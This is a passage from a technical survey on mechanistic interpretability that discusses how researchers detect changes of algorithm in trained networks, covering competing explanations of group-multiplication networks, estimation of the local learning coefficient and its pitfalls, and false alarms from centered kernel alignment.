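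The researchers had substantial evidence. Patterns from two irreducible representations explained 84.8 percent of the variation in one network's scores. Using only those patterns lowered the test loss by 70 percent, and deleting everything else left the loss unchanged. The researchers also reported finding the matrices in the embeddings and their products in the hidden neurons.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. On their account, a typical neuron tests one fact about the combined shuffle, such as whether it takes the card in position 1 to position 5. The first shuffle takes that card to some position, and the second takes a card from some position to position 5. If these two positions are the same, the combined shuffle takes the card from position 1 to position 5. The network assigns each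 position a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. It subtracts the number for the second position from the number for the first, so the result is zero exactly when the positions match. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and final positions, identify the shuffle.

The shuffles that pass a test like this form a coset, which is a shifted copy of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one). Stander and colleagues compared every neuron with all 156 subgroups of the five-card group and found that nearly every neuron had a roughly constant value on each coset of some subgroup. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks.

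They then intervened on the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both had no effect, as the cancellation account predicts. Replacing the neurons' ReLU activation function with the absolute value lowered the loss further. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so a single neuron detects only half of the failed tests with ReLU but all of them with the absolute value.

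Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence for it fits a coset-based algorithm equally well, because neurons that are constant on the right cosets also concentrate on particular irreducible representations.

### How both accounts passed their tests

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. In their description, each neuron uses a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For the main representation of the five-card group, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Any neuron weights with this structure concentrate on a single representation and are constant on cosets. Both earlier accounts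 therefore described real properties of the neurons, but neither fully explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a proof of the network's accuracy. A program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. An input counts as proved correct if, in the idealised network, the correct answer's lead over every other answer is larger than this possible error. If an explanation omits something important, the possible error is large and few inputs can be proved correct.

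The researchers trained 100 networks on the five-card group. The minimum accuracy guaranteed by the coset explanation was 0 percent for every network, while the minimum guaranteed by the new explanation averaged 50.4 percent. The new guarantee was near 100 percent for about half the networks and 0 percent for most of the others. Many of the failures had features that did not fit the new explanation. All 100 networks had the two properties that the earlier accounts relied on, so a detector that checked for either property would have classified them all as fully understood.

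Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold. The results went in the same direction as before, so the interventions falsely confirmed the explanation. An intervention can refute an explanation whose prediction fails, but a successful prediction is weak evidence if rival explanations predict the same result. The proofs have the opposite weakness, because a high guarantee strongly supports an explanation but a guarantee of zero may only mean that the method of proof was too conservative.

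More recent theory partly supports the representation account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training an idealised network almost always drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation. The proof assumes a squaring activation function and training on every pair of elements. It explains why neurons concentrate on representations but does not settle how the ReLU networks in the dispute combine them.

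### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues see a single algorithm behind the clock and the pizza, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose that a neuron's response in a network adding modulo 66 is a wave with frequency 11. The wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder when divided by 6. These numbers form a coset. Modulo 67, the same wave does not repeat exactly, but numbers six apart still produce almost the same response. They call a run of such numbers an approximate coset. Each approximate coset is one of the groups of candidates whose overlap gives the answer.

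The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of *n*. By their formula, six random frequencies for *n* = 113, or nine for *n* = 11,300, are enough to give at least a 90 percent chance that the right answer leads every other by more than a tenth of its own score. The number of frequencies in trained networks also followed a logarithmic curve. Networks adding modulo 66 favoured frequencies with exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

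Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues challenged the distinction more directly. In the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, they found that the hidden neurons responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together, which is the same dependence on *a* − *b* that was supposed to distinguish the pizza. They also found that networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, arrange the inputs on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither earlier account had described this arrangement. The researchers found it through a general analysis of the activations' shape, although they first had to sort the neurons by frequency.

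At this higher level of description, a flat restricted loss would be correct during a change from clock to pizza, but at the level of the circuit it would mean that the measure had failed to detect the change. The reply changes how to classify the difference, but the two networks still had very different gradients.

The higher level can also be too broad. McCracken and colleagues' proof covers any neuron whose response is a wave, so the definition includes a very wide range of wave-based methods. A detector set to that level would miss a change from one such method to another, even if the new one was unforeseen and mattered to the researcher. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that approximate cosets explain networks trained on every group, but this relies on the coset account that Wu and colleagues found incomplete.

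### Testing several candidates

One remedy is to test each checkpoint against a library of candidate algorithms. The 156 subgroups that Stander and colleagues searched form such a library, although they all belong to one family. The search must cover the whole family because researchers still find out only after training which representations a network has learned (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) used a smaller library. They trained networks to add modulo 31 with different learning rules, or ways of calculating and applying the weight updates. They tested the networks that grokked for the Fourier algorithm and the alternative that Zhong and colleagues had described, using the input frequencies and how well a trigonometric formula fitted the scores. Every learning rule that produced grokking led to the Fourier algorithm.

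The circuits varied much more. A standard rule concentrated the computation in the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, while a modified rule spread it over 254. Switching rules after grokking redistributed the weights while test accuracy stayed above 95 percent. This could be a useful negative control, because a detector that compared weights or circuit size might report an algorithm switch where the library check found none.

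A library can't identify an algorithm that isn't in it, and the gap may be large even for modular addition. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if its embeddings were almost perfect waves. Of the transformers that reached 100 percent accuracy, only 34 percent of those with one layer met this standard, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The rest had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, most of which the researchers left unexplained. Some of these networks could still use combinations of waves, but a library containing only the clock and the pizza would have no reliable label for them. It needs a "none of these" result and a rule for when the best match is too poor to accept.

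### Measuring what the known algorithm leaves unexplained

A second remedy is to measure how much of the network's behaviour the known algorithm fails to explain. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the pizza network and fitted both formulas to its scores. The clock formula left about 25 percent of the variation unexplained, and the pizza formula less than 1 percent. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the clock formula left 5 percent unexplained. That was a different network with all its frequencies intact, so the difference between 5 and 25 percent is only a rough guide to how large a jump to expect.

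A rise in this unexplained share during training could reveal a move away from the clock even if restricted loss stayed level. The share measures what restricted loss discards, which is everything outside the clock's waves, including the dependence on *a* − *b* that distinguishes the pizza.

Researchers can also measure the unexplained part by comparing the network's loss with the loss that the known algorithm achieves alone. This shows whether the unexplained part affects performance, but it is less sensitive to a change of algorithm. In Chughtai and colleagues' network, the two representations left about 15 percent of the variation in the scores unexplained, yet deleting that part did not change the loss. Their account of the network therefore passed this check, but later researchers disputed it.

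Even a perfect match between formula and scores would not show which intermediate steps the network uses. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes this objection to the original clock analysis, which identified the formula for the scores but did not explain how the hidden neurons compute it. Wu and colleagues' proofs are a stricter version of the check because they compare the explanation with the network's actual weights. They are also much harder to apply, because the researcher must first build a working idealised network from the explanation.

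### When the known algorithm stops mattering

A progress measure can sometimes show that a different algorithm has replaced the old one without showing what the new one is. Suppose that deleting the key frequencies used to ruin a network's answers but now does little harm, so excluded loss has fallen from a high level to near the ordinary loss. If the intact network still answers correctly, it must now have another way to produce those answers. A rise in restricted loss while ordinary loss stays low would also suggest that the old algorithm is no longer sufficient.

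A progress measure could also suggest that the network has replaced its original algorithm when it has not. The network might use the same algorithm at new frequencies, just as Nanda and colleagues' separate runs settled on different ones. A measure tied to the original frequencies would then indicate a change even though the algorithm is the same. Repeating the deletion for every frequency would help to rule this out. The network might also have developed a second method while still using the first. Deleting the first would then do little harm because the second can compensate, so the researcher would know that an alternative exists but not that it has replaced the original.

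A measure that stays level is harder to interpret than one that changes, because the old algorithm may still be running or a new one may have kept the property being measured, as the pizza algorithm keeps the waves used by the clock algorithm. Adding a measure of a different property, such as gradient symmetricity, makes it less likely that an unforeseen replacement would leave every measure unchanged. The researcher still has to work out what the replacement is, as Zhong and colleagues had to do after they found that the clock algorithm didn't explain their network.

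## Which switches does the learning coefficient register?

Restricted loss, excluded loss and gradient symmetricity all start from something researchers know or suspect about the algorithm, but computing the local learning coefficient (LLC) takes only a network's weights, its loss function and some data. The LLC describes how many ways there are to adjust the weights slightly without making the loss much worse. Two algorithms that give the same answers may depend on the weights in different ways, so a switch between them could change the LLC even if performance stays the same.

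### Measuring the volume of nearby solutions

Think of the loss as the height of a landscape, with one position for every possible setting of the weights. Around a low point there is a region where the loss is within some small amount ε of the minimum. As ε gets smaller, so does the volume of this region. When ε is small, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The full formula also contains a power of log(1/ε), which changes much more slowly.)

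In a network with a single weight *w* and loss *w*², the region where the loss is at most ε runs from −√ε to √ε. Its length is 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the *w*² region by a factor of 100 but the *w*⁴ region by only 10. The *w*⁴ minimum is more degenerate, meaning that more values of *w* near 0 are almost as good as 0 itself.

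When the loss is a sum of terms that each involve a different weight, the contributions add up. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give examples like these for a network with three weights:

| Loss | LLC | Contribution of each weight |
|---|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃² | 3/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 |
| 100*w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃² | 3/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 |
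| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 |
| *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ | 1 | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 |

The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of weights that matter, where a weight that matters only a little counts as a fraction of one. It doesn't depend on steepness, so the factor of 100 has no effect. In real networks it is well below half the number of weights, because many changes to the weights cancel out. For example, if a neuron squares its input, doubling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged.

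Researchers often describe the loss landscape by its curvature instead, using second derivatives. These are zero both for a weight that the network ignores and for one that affects the loss through *w*⁴, so curvature cannot distinguish the two.

### The trade-off between loss and complexity

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can produce the same behaviour. The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. The probability of a region around a low point is proportional to e^(−*F*), where *F* is the region's free energy. For *n* training examples,

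*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

where *L* is the average loss at the low point and log is the natural logarithm. A region can have low free energy because it fits the data well or because it has a low LLC. The loss term grows faster with *n*, so a good fit matters more as data accumulates.

Suppose that one solution is simple but slightly inaccurate, while another has a loss lower by δ*L* and an LLC higher by δλ. They are equally probable at a critical sample size *n*\*, where

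*n*\* / log *n*\* = δλ / δ*L*

If δλ is 5 and δ*L* is 0.01, the right-hand side is 500 and *n*\* is about 4,170:

| Examples | Advantage of lower loss (*n* × 0.01) | Advantage of lower LLC (5 × log *n*) | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | Simple |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | Accurate |

The preference changes abruptly because these numbers are exponents. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution is about 45 billion times as probable as the accurate one. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for agents that learn from rewards. They note that the formula leaves out smaller terms that could delay or even remove the transition.

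Unlike Bayesian learning, ordinary training follows a single path through the weights, often passing over the same data many times, and nobody has worked out exactly how the two are related. The formula still suggests that the LLC should usually rise when a network switches to a solution with lower loss. One proposed example is a transformer that replaces ridge regression, a general method, with memorised answers to its training tasks.

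For a silent switch, δ*L* is close to zero and there is no critical sample size. The solution with the lower LLC is preferable however much data there is, so the theory predicts that the LLC will fall while the loss stays flat, but not when this will happen. Hoogland and colleagues point out that nobody has a full theoretical account of stages in which the LLC falls.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

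Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead start from a checkpoint, wander around nearby weight settings at random and record how much the loss rises. The usual method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step combines a move downhill on a small batch of data, a pull back towards the checkpoint and some random noise. The estimate is

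λ̂ = *n*β × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

where β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the walk prefers low loss. If the surroundings are degenerate, the walk can go a long way without much increase in loss, which gives a low estimate.

The formula gives the right answer in the simple cases. With *n*β = 100 and no pull towards the checkpoint, an ideal walk on *w*² has an average loss of 0.005, so the formula gives 100 × 0.005 = 1/2. On *w*⁴ the average loss is 0.0025, which gives 1/4.

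A researcher has to choose several settings, and each can spoil the estimate:

| Setting | If too small | If too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | The walk has not explored enough by the time it ends | The walk becomes unstable and the estimate explodes |
| Pull towards the checkpoint | The walk escapes to a better solution | The walk stays too close to see the shape of the landscape |
| *n*β | The walk may cross into a different solution's region | The walk hardly moves, so the estimate is noisy |

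Researchers run several walks, called chains, and average the results. For a language model with about 3 million weights, Hoogland and colleagues used 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. This took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, though they later greatly reduced the time by running fewer chains. They also repeated the same sequence of random noise at every checkpoint so that chance would contribute less to the differences between checkpoints.

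In theory, the LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network is rarely at one during training. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough. They say that why this happens is an open problem.

The **refined LLC** applies the same idea to one part of a network, such as a single attention head. The researcher freezes all the other weights and measures the landscape as only that part varies. Elliott and colleagues describe earlier work that used refined LLCs to detect heads taking on different roles during training and also found an unfamiliar "multigram" circuit. The method requires no theory of what a head does, but the researcher has to decide which weights to group together.

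### Finding stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide training into stages automatically. They reasoned that a network settles briefly near one solution before moving towards another, so the LLC should level off between periods of change. They smoothed the LLC curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time and placed a boundary wherever the slope was close to zero. Any switch should therefore happen between the boundaries rather than at them.

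They tried this on the language model, a two-layer transformer made only of attention heads, and on a smaller transformer that learned linear regression. The regression model received pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input. The method found five stages in each model:

| Model and stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Learned to predict each word or word fragment from the one before it |
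| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Began to use position and learned common short sequences |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two heads increasingly attended to the previous item |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two later heads completed an induction circuit |
| Language 5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Learned the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples |
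| Regression 3 and 4 | 40,000–320,000 | Became less reliable on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 5 | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

An induction circuit looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again.

Two of the regression model's four boundaries were clearly visible in the loss, but the language model's boundaries were not. Curvature measurements on the regression model showed only one of its four boundaries. The stages were fairly repeatable. Over five training runs of each model, the first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared every time, although the final language stage split into two in three of the runs.

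The third and fourth regression stages are the most relevant to silent switches. During these stages, the model kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on large ones, which resembles the unusual-input case. The LLC also fell considerably. Many weights in the final normalisation layer, which rescales activations before the output, went to zero. The prediction came to depend on only a few internal dimensions, so many other weights stopped affecting the output. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the fall. It is not clear that the model's regression procedure also changed.

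Eight of the ten stages coincided with a change that the researchers could describe, but that isn't an accuracy rate, because they looked for changes after finding the stages and used many measurements suited to each task. Something is nearly always changing during training, so a similar search might also succeed between boundaries placed at random. The two unexplained stages can't be counted as false positives either, because the measurements could have missed a change. Hoogland and colleagues also say that there is too much noise late in training to conclude whether the last language stage divides further.

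The rule also requires human judgement. The boundaries depend on how often the researchers save checkpoints, how much they smooth the curve, whether they use training time or its logarithm, and how flat a slope must be to count as a plateau. Once these choices are fixed, the rest is automatic. A fair test would fix them on some training runs and count alarms on others.

A boundary doesn't necessarily mark when a mechanism starts to form. The heads that later made up the induction circuit began to share information during the second language stage, before the circuit was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs.

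### Memorising and generalising in modular addition

Grokking is a natural test for the LLC because the network moves from one solution to another after its training accuracy has reached its maximum. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, to add modulo 53. Each network started from a different random initialization and trained on 40 percent of the possible pairs. They estimated the LLC from the training data alone.

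On average, the LLC rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on held-out pairs climbed. Training accuracy hardly changed over this period. Similar curves appeared when the researchers varied the modulus, the network's width, the learning rate and the weight decay. They interpret the pattern as a move from a complicated basin, where the network memorises, to a simpler one, where it generalises. (A basin is the region around a low point in the landscape.)

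This is good evidence that the LLC can register a switch that doesn't show up in performance on the training data, even if researchers know nothing about the Fourier waves involved. It is weaker evidence that the LLC is useful in practice, because a held-out test set would also have revealed the switch. Cullen and colleagues compared the LLC with loss, accuracy and curvature. That comparison doesn't establish whether the LLC's peak corresponds to the formation of the new circuit or to the later cleanup that Nanda and colleagues described.

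Their theory doesn't predict the fall as directly as one might expect. It includes separate formulas for the LLC of the two kinds of solution. With modulus *p* and *K* hidden neurons, the memorising solution has an LLC between ½*p*(2*p* − 1) and ½*pK*, while the generalising solution has one of ½*K*(3*p* − 1). For the main experiment, where *p* was 53 and *K* was 1,024, these come to:

- between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorising
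- about 80,900 for generalising

Taken at face value, the formulas make the generalising solution more complex, the opposite of what the experiment found. One reason is that the memorising formula treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights, while the generalising formula counts both layers. The generalising formula also assumes that all the neurons do distinct work. Cullen and colleagues allow for a smaller effective number, but it would have to be 343 or lower to bring the generalising value down to even the top of the memorising range. The fall is therefore a measured result, which they did not derive from the formulas.

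The LLC also grew in proportion to the network's width, although networks of every width eventually generalised. A high or low LLC therefore does not identify an algorithm, and only changes within one network are informative.

The end of training is harder to interpret. After both accuracies had levelled off, the LLC kept falling and then plateaued, while a measure of total curvature began to rise. Cullen and colleagues think that weight decay was simplifying the network's internal representation without changing its answers. If so, an alarm based on a falling LLC would keep sounding after the switch was over. This would be a false positive only if removing leftovers from an old algorithm doesn't count as a change of algorithm.

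### Attention heads that change roles

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025), the LLC changed when attention heads began dividing their work differently. The researchers trained one-layer transformers to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. At each step, the network selects the smallest number in the list larger than the current one and copies it to the output.

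In a two-head network, the heads at first copied overlapping ranges of numbers, then divided the numbers so that each handled separate blocks. The LLC fell as this happened, which suggests that the divided arrangement was simpler than the overlapping one. The division also formed without weight decay, though less cleanly.

When the numbers in the lists were closer together, this arrangement did not last. One head's blocks gradually shrank while the other's grew, and the LLC fell further, reaching its minimum when the shrinking head could not cover any less. That head then switched to copy-suppression, working against copying across the entire range, while the other head copied every number. A rule that places boundaries where the LLC stops falling would have marked this switch.

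The two arrangements clearly differ in their components but perhaps not in their procedure, since the network still finds the next larger number and copies it. Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average did not change accuracy and raised the loss only slightly, so by then the other head was doing nearly all the sorting.

In a three-head network from the same study, the third head switched from copying a small range of numbers to copy-suppression at around step 5,859, but neither the LLC nor the ordinary loss registered the change. The only sign among the summary measures was better performance on closely spaced lists, which the network had not been trained on. The third head had copied such a small range of numbers that its change of role may have been too small to affect the LLC.

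Urdshals and Urdshals also trained a network with a single head, so labour could not be divided between heads. Its LLC still fell slightly. New patterns appeared in the head's copying circuit at the same time, so the network was not a clean negative control, and the fall may not be a false positive for a detector of divided labour.

Urdshals and Urdshals say that copy-suppression has a considerably lower LLC than divided labour, but they estimated the two values on different data, with different step sizes and different strengths of pull towards the checkpoint. The falls in LLC within each training run don't have this problem. They also chose their stages by eye, using the heads' circuits as well as the LLC, so their study does not test how well the LLC would have worked alone.

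### An agent whose behaviour stays the same

Elliott and colleagues studied an agent that learns by trial and error, a simulated mouse on an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward is larger if it arrives sooner. The cheese is often in the top-left corner and otherwise anywhere on the grid. The researchers replaced the loss with regret, which is the difference between the best possible average reward and the agent's own.

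The agent typically went through three phases, separated by sudden drops in regret. Over 25 training runs, the average LLC increased from one phase to the next:

| Phase | Behaviour | Average LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
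| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

This agrees with the predicted trade-off between regret and complexity. It is an easy test of detection, because the agent's behaviour and regret changed at the same times as the LLC.

Within the third phase, the LLC gradually fell in every run even though the agent's policy (its probability of making each move in each position) did not change significantly. The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the policy for all of them. A trained network's behaviour can rarely be checked this thoroughly, and the check makes this example close to the same-output case.

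Elliott and colleagues attribute the fall to training finding a simpler representation of the same policy. That could involve a reorganisation, such as replacing one way of locating the cheese with another, or the network could still locate the cheese in the same way but without weights that it didn't need. The behaviour may also have changed slightly, since there are usually many shortest routes to the cheese and the third phase includes all of them.

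The LLC can't distinguish a hidden reorganisation, which would make the fall a detection of a silent switch, from mere tidying, which would make it a false alarm for anyone interested in the agent's procedure. Elliott and colleagues suggest estimating refined LLCs for individual layers, which could show which layer changed. Someone would then have to examine that layer's function at an early and a late checkpoint to find out whether the procedure had changed.

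### Drift where no transition occurs

Few researchers have checked what the LLC does when there is nothing to detect. In a 2026 forum post, one researcher described such a test on toy models of superposition, which are very small networks that compress several features into fewer internal dimensions (here, two) and are trained to recover them. The expected event was a jump in effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the weights use, from about 1.81 to 2.00.

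Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings showed the textbook pattern of a plateau followed by a jump. At a clean jump, the LLC was consistently higher than at randomly chosen points in the same run. Features formed separately and much earlier, at around step 700. The LLC tracked the later jump in rank rather than the formation of features.

The researcher then varied the sparsity of the data, which is how often features are absent. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network kept two features and did not go through a transition, but the LLC still drifted about three times as much as at 0.7, the standard setting. An alarm threshold low enough to catch the transition at 0.7 would probably have triggered a false alarm at 0.3.

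This comes closer to a negative control than anything in the positive studies, but it has serious limits. It is one author's work on a toy model. The drift measures how much the LLC moved overall, whereas Hoogland and colleagues look for plateaus, and a curve can drift a long way without forming any. The network at 0.3 was also still learning to represent its two features, so it was changing even without the expected transition. The scarcity of textbook jumps reflects how these networks train, not how well the LLC works, and mainly shows the danger of testing a detector on a single run.

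The result is strong evidence against treating every change in the LLC as a sign of a new circuit. A usable detector would need a baseline for how much the LLC drifts in ordinary training, and that amount seems to vary with the data.

### When the sampler gives the wrong answer

Some of the movement in an LLC curve may come from the estimation method. Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of a single trained network many times, varying only the step size and the pull towards the checkpoint. The estimates differed by orders of magnitude. They conclude that estimates can be meaningfully compared only if the settings stay the same.

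Keeping the settings constant doesn't remove the problem, as the *w*² example shows. If *n*β is 100 and the pull adds a penalty of 100*w*² to the 100*w*² from the loss, an ideal walk stays closer to the checkpoint and the estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/4. This is the correct value for *w*⁴, so the pull has made an ordinary minimum look degenerate.

If the loss then becomes nine times steeper, the true LLC is still 1/2, but the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.45. A pull towards the checkpoint makes the estimate depend on steepness, which does not affect the true LLC. All the studies of trained networks described above used some form of pull. Their estimates could therefore rise or fall without any change in degeneracy if training only made a network's existing solution steeper or shallower.

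*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks to find out which can be trusted. These networks multiply their input by several matrices in a row, and mathematicians have worked out their exact LLCs. The largest had about 100 million weights.

Ordinary SGLD could give accurate estimates, but only in a narrow range of step sizes where many of its other estimates diverged. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, was accurate over a wider range. It was also better at ranking networks by LLC, which matters more than the exact value for detecting a change.

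With too large a step, the RMSProp variant gave absurdly high values or no number at all, so the mistake was obvious, but SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate without clear warning. Hitchcock and Hoogland saw this when they applied the samplers to single attention heads in a language model, where the true value is unknown. Hoogland and colleagues, Cullen and colleagues, and Urdshals and Urdshals all used SGLD, though they chose its settings carefully. Elliott and colleagues used a preconditioned version.

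SGLD was also accurate at typical solutions of the linear networks but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. If the same happens in other networks, SGLD would exaggerate the fall in the LLC as a network moves to a more degenerate solution. The estimate would still move in the right direction, but the size of the fall would not be a reliable measure of how much had changed.

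A careful study would therefore repeat the estimates with several settings, and preferably with two samplers. It would also check the settings at early checkpoints, because Hoogland and colleagues found that some settings that work well at the end of training fail near the beginning. If the estimated LLC falls with only one choice of settings or sampler, the fall is more likely to come from the sampler than from the network.

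### What a single number cannot separate

Even a perfect estimate of the LLC would still miss some switches, because very different solutions can have the same LLC. Two of the three-weight examples above have an LLC of 1. One has the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂² and doesn't use its third weight, while the other has the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ and uses all three. A researcher who compared checkpoints at these two solutions would see no difference in the LLC. It might rise or fall in between, but the researcher would notice only if they had saved checkpoints at the right time.

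An unchanged LLC is sometimes the right result. Suppose a network that adds modulo 113 changes its key frequencies but still uses the Fourier algorithm. Replacing every number *a* with 59*a* modulo 113 turns waves of frequency 14 into waves of frequency 35 and keeps correct sums correct. If the network's frequencies all change in this way, its new weights are the old ones in a different order, so the LLC over the full set of pairs is the same. Excluded loss at the original frequencies would change, so the LLC is less likely to give a false positive in this case.

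Changes in different components can also cancel. Suppose that the loss goes from *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ to *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂², as might happen in a very simplified picture of two attention heads exchanging roles:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refined LLC of *w*₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Refined LLC of *w*₂ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| LLC of the whole network | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The refined LLCs reveal an exchange that the whole-network LLC does not. They sum to the total here only because the two weights affect the loss separately. In a real network the components interact, so their refined LLCs need not sum to the total. Changes can also cancel within a component, and a researcher who measures one head at a time could miss a mechanism spread thinly over many heads.

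Other switches may change the learning coefficient too little to detect. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated their estimates for the regression model with different random noise, the results had a standard deviation of about 4.2. The difference between two independent estimates would therefore have a standard deviation of about 6, which is more than the gap of 5 in the worked example of a critical sample size. Using the same noise at every checkpoint should help, but Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to produce separate stages.

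The LLC also depends on the choice of data, because it describes the loss on particular examples. In the sorting network with three heads, the change that did not show up in the LLC improved performance on closely spaced lists. An LLC estimated on those lists might have registered the change, but a researcher would have needed a reason to try them.

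## Can similarity scores tell whether two checkpoints run the same algorithm?

The LLC is calculated for each checkpoint separately, and very different solutions can have the same value. A similarity score compares two checkpoints directly, usually through their activations on the same inputs. Researchers can calculate the score without describing either algorithm. To use it to detect a change of algorithm, they have to assume that activations stay similar while the algorithm stays the same and become less similar when it changes, and either assumption can be wrong.

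### How centered kernel alignment works

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) defines a representational similarity measure as a function that takes two sets of activations, recorded on the same inputs, and returns a score. The two networks can have different numbers of neurons. The dominant measure of this kind is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Its usual, linear version works like this:

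1. Record every neuron's activation on *n* inputs, and subtract each neuron's average.
2. For each pair of inputs, multiply the two activations of each neuron and add up the products. This gives an *n*-by-*n* table of how alike the network makes each pair of inputs.
3. Make the same table for the other checkpoint.
4. Treat each table as one long list of numbers, and find the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

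The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. If *X* and *Y* hold the centred activations, with one row per input, then

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ means squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

Reordering the neurons, rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one number does not change CKA. This is useful because the network can still compute the same function after any of these operations, as long as the next layer compensates. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, generalizes this into the rule that a statistic meant to describe a network's function must keep its value under any change to the weights that preserves that function.

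Some statistics change when a network is rewritten in a way that leaves its outputs the same. Karasan rotated the internal coordinates of five language models, which did not affect their outputs, and applied a common method for counting the important dimensions in their activations. In one set of 1,200 comparisons, the count changed in 1,141. Rotations don't change CKA, but some other rewrites that preserve the outputs do.

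### A false alarm from rescaling

Suppose a layer has two neurons and a researcher compares checkpoints on four inputs. The neurons' activations are (1, 1) on input A, (1, −1) on B, (−1, 1) on C and (−1, −1) on D. These four points are the corners of a square, and the two neurons' activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Now multiply the first neuron's activation by 10 and divide the weights that read it by 10. The next layer receives exactly what it received before, but the square has become a long rectangle. Input A's row of the similarity table changes like this:

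| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 2 | 101 |
| A and B | 0 | 99 |
| A and C | 0 | −99 |
| A and D | −2 | −101 |

The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so the cosine is 404 / (2.83 × 200.01), or about 0.71. Scaling by only 2 gives 0.86, and no amount of scaling takes the score below 0.707 in this example.

A network with ReLU neurons can be rescaled in this way because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The rescaled network probably runs the same algorithm under any useful definition of the term, so an alarm here would be a false positive.

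Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that there is no safe lower limit. They take a network that uses two uncorrelated features and build two versions of it. The first has *M* copies of the neuron for feature 1 and one neuron for feature 2. The second has one neuron for feature 1 and *M* copies for feature 2. In each version, the copies share the original neuron's output weight equally, so both versions compute exactly the same function. Their CKA is 2*M*/(*M*² + 1):

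| Copies (*M*) | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
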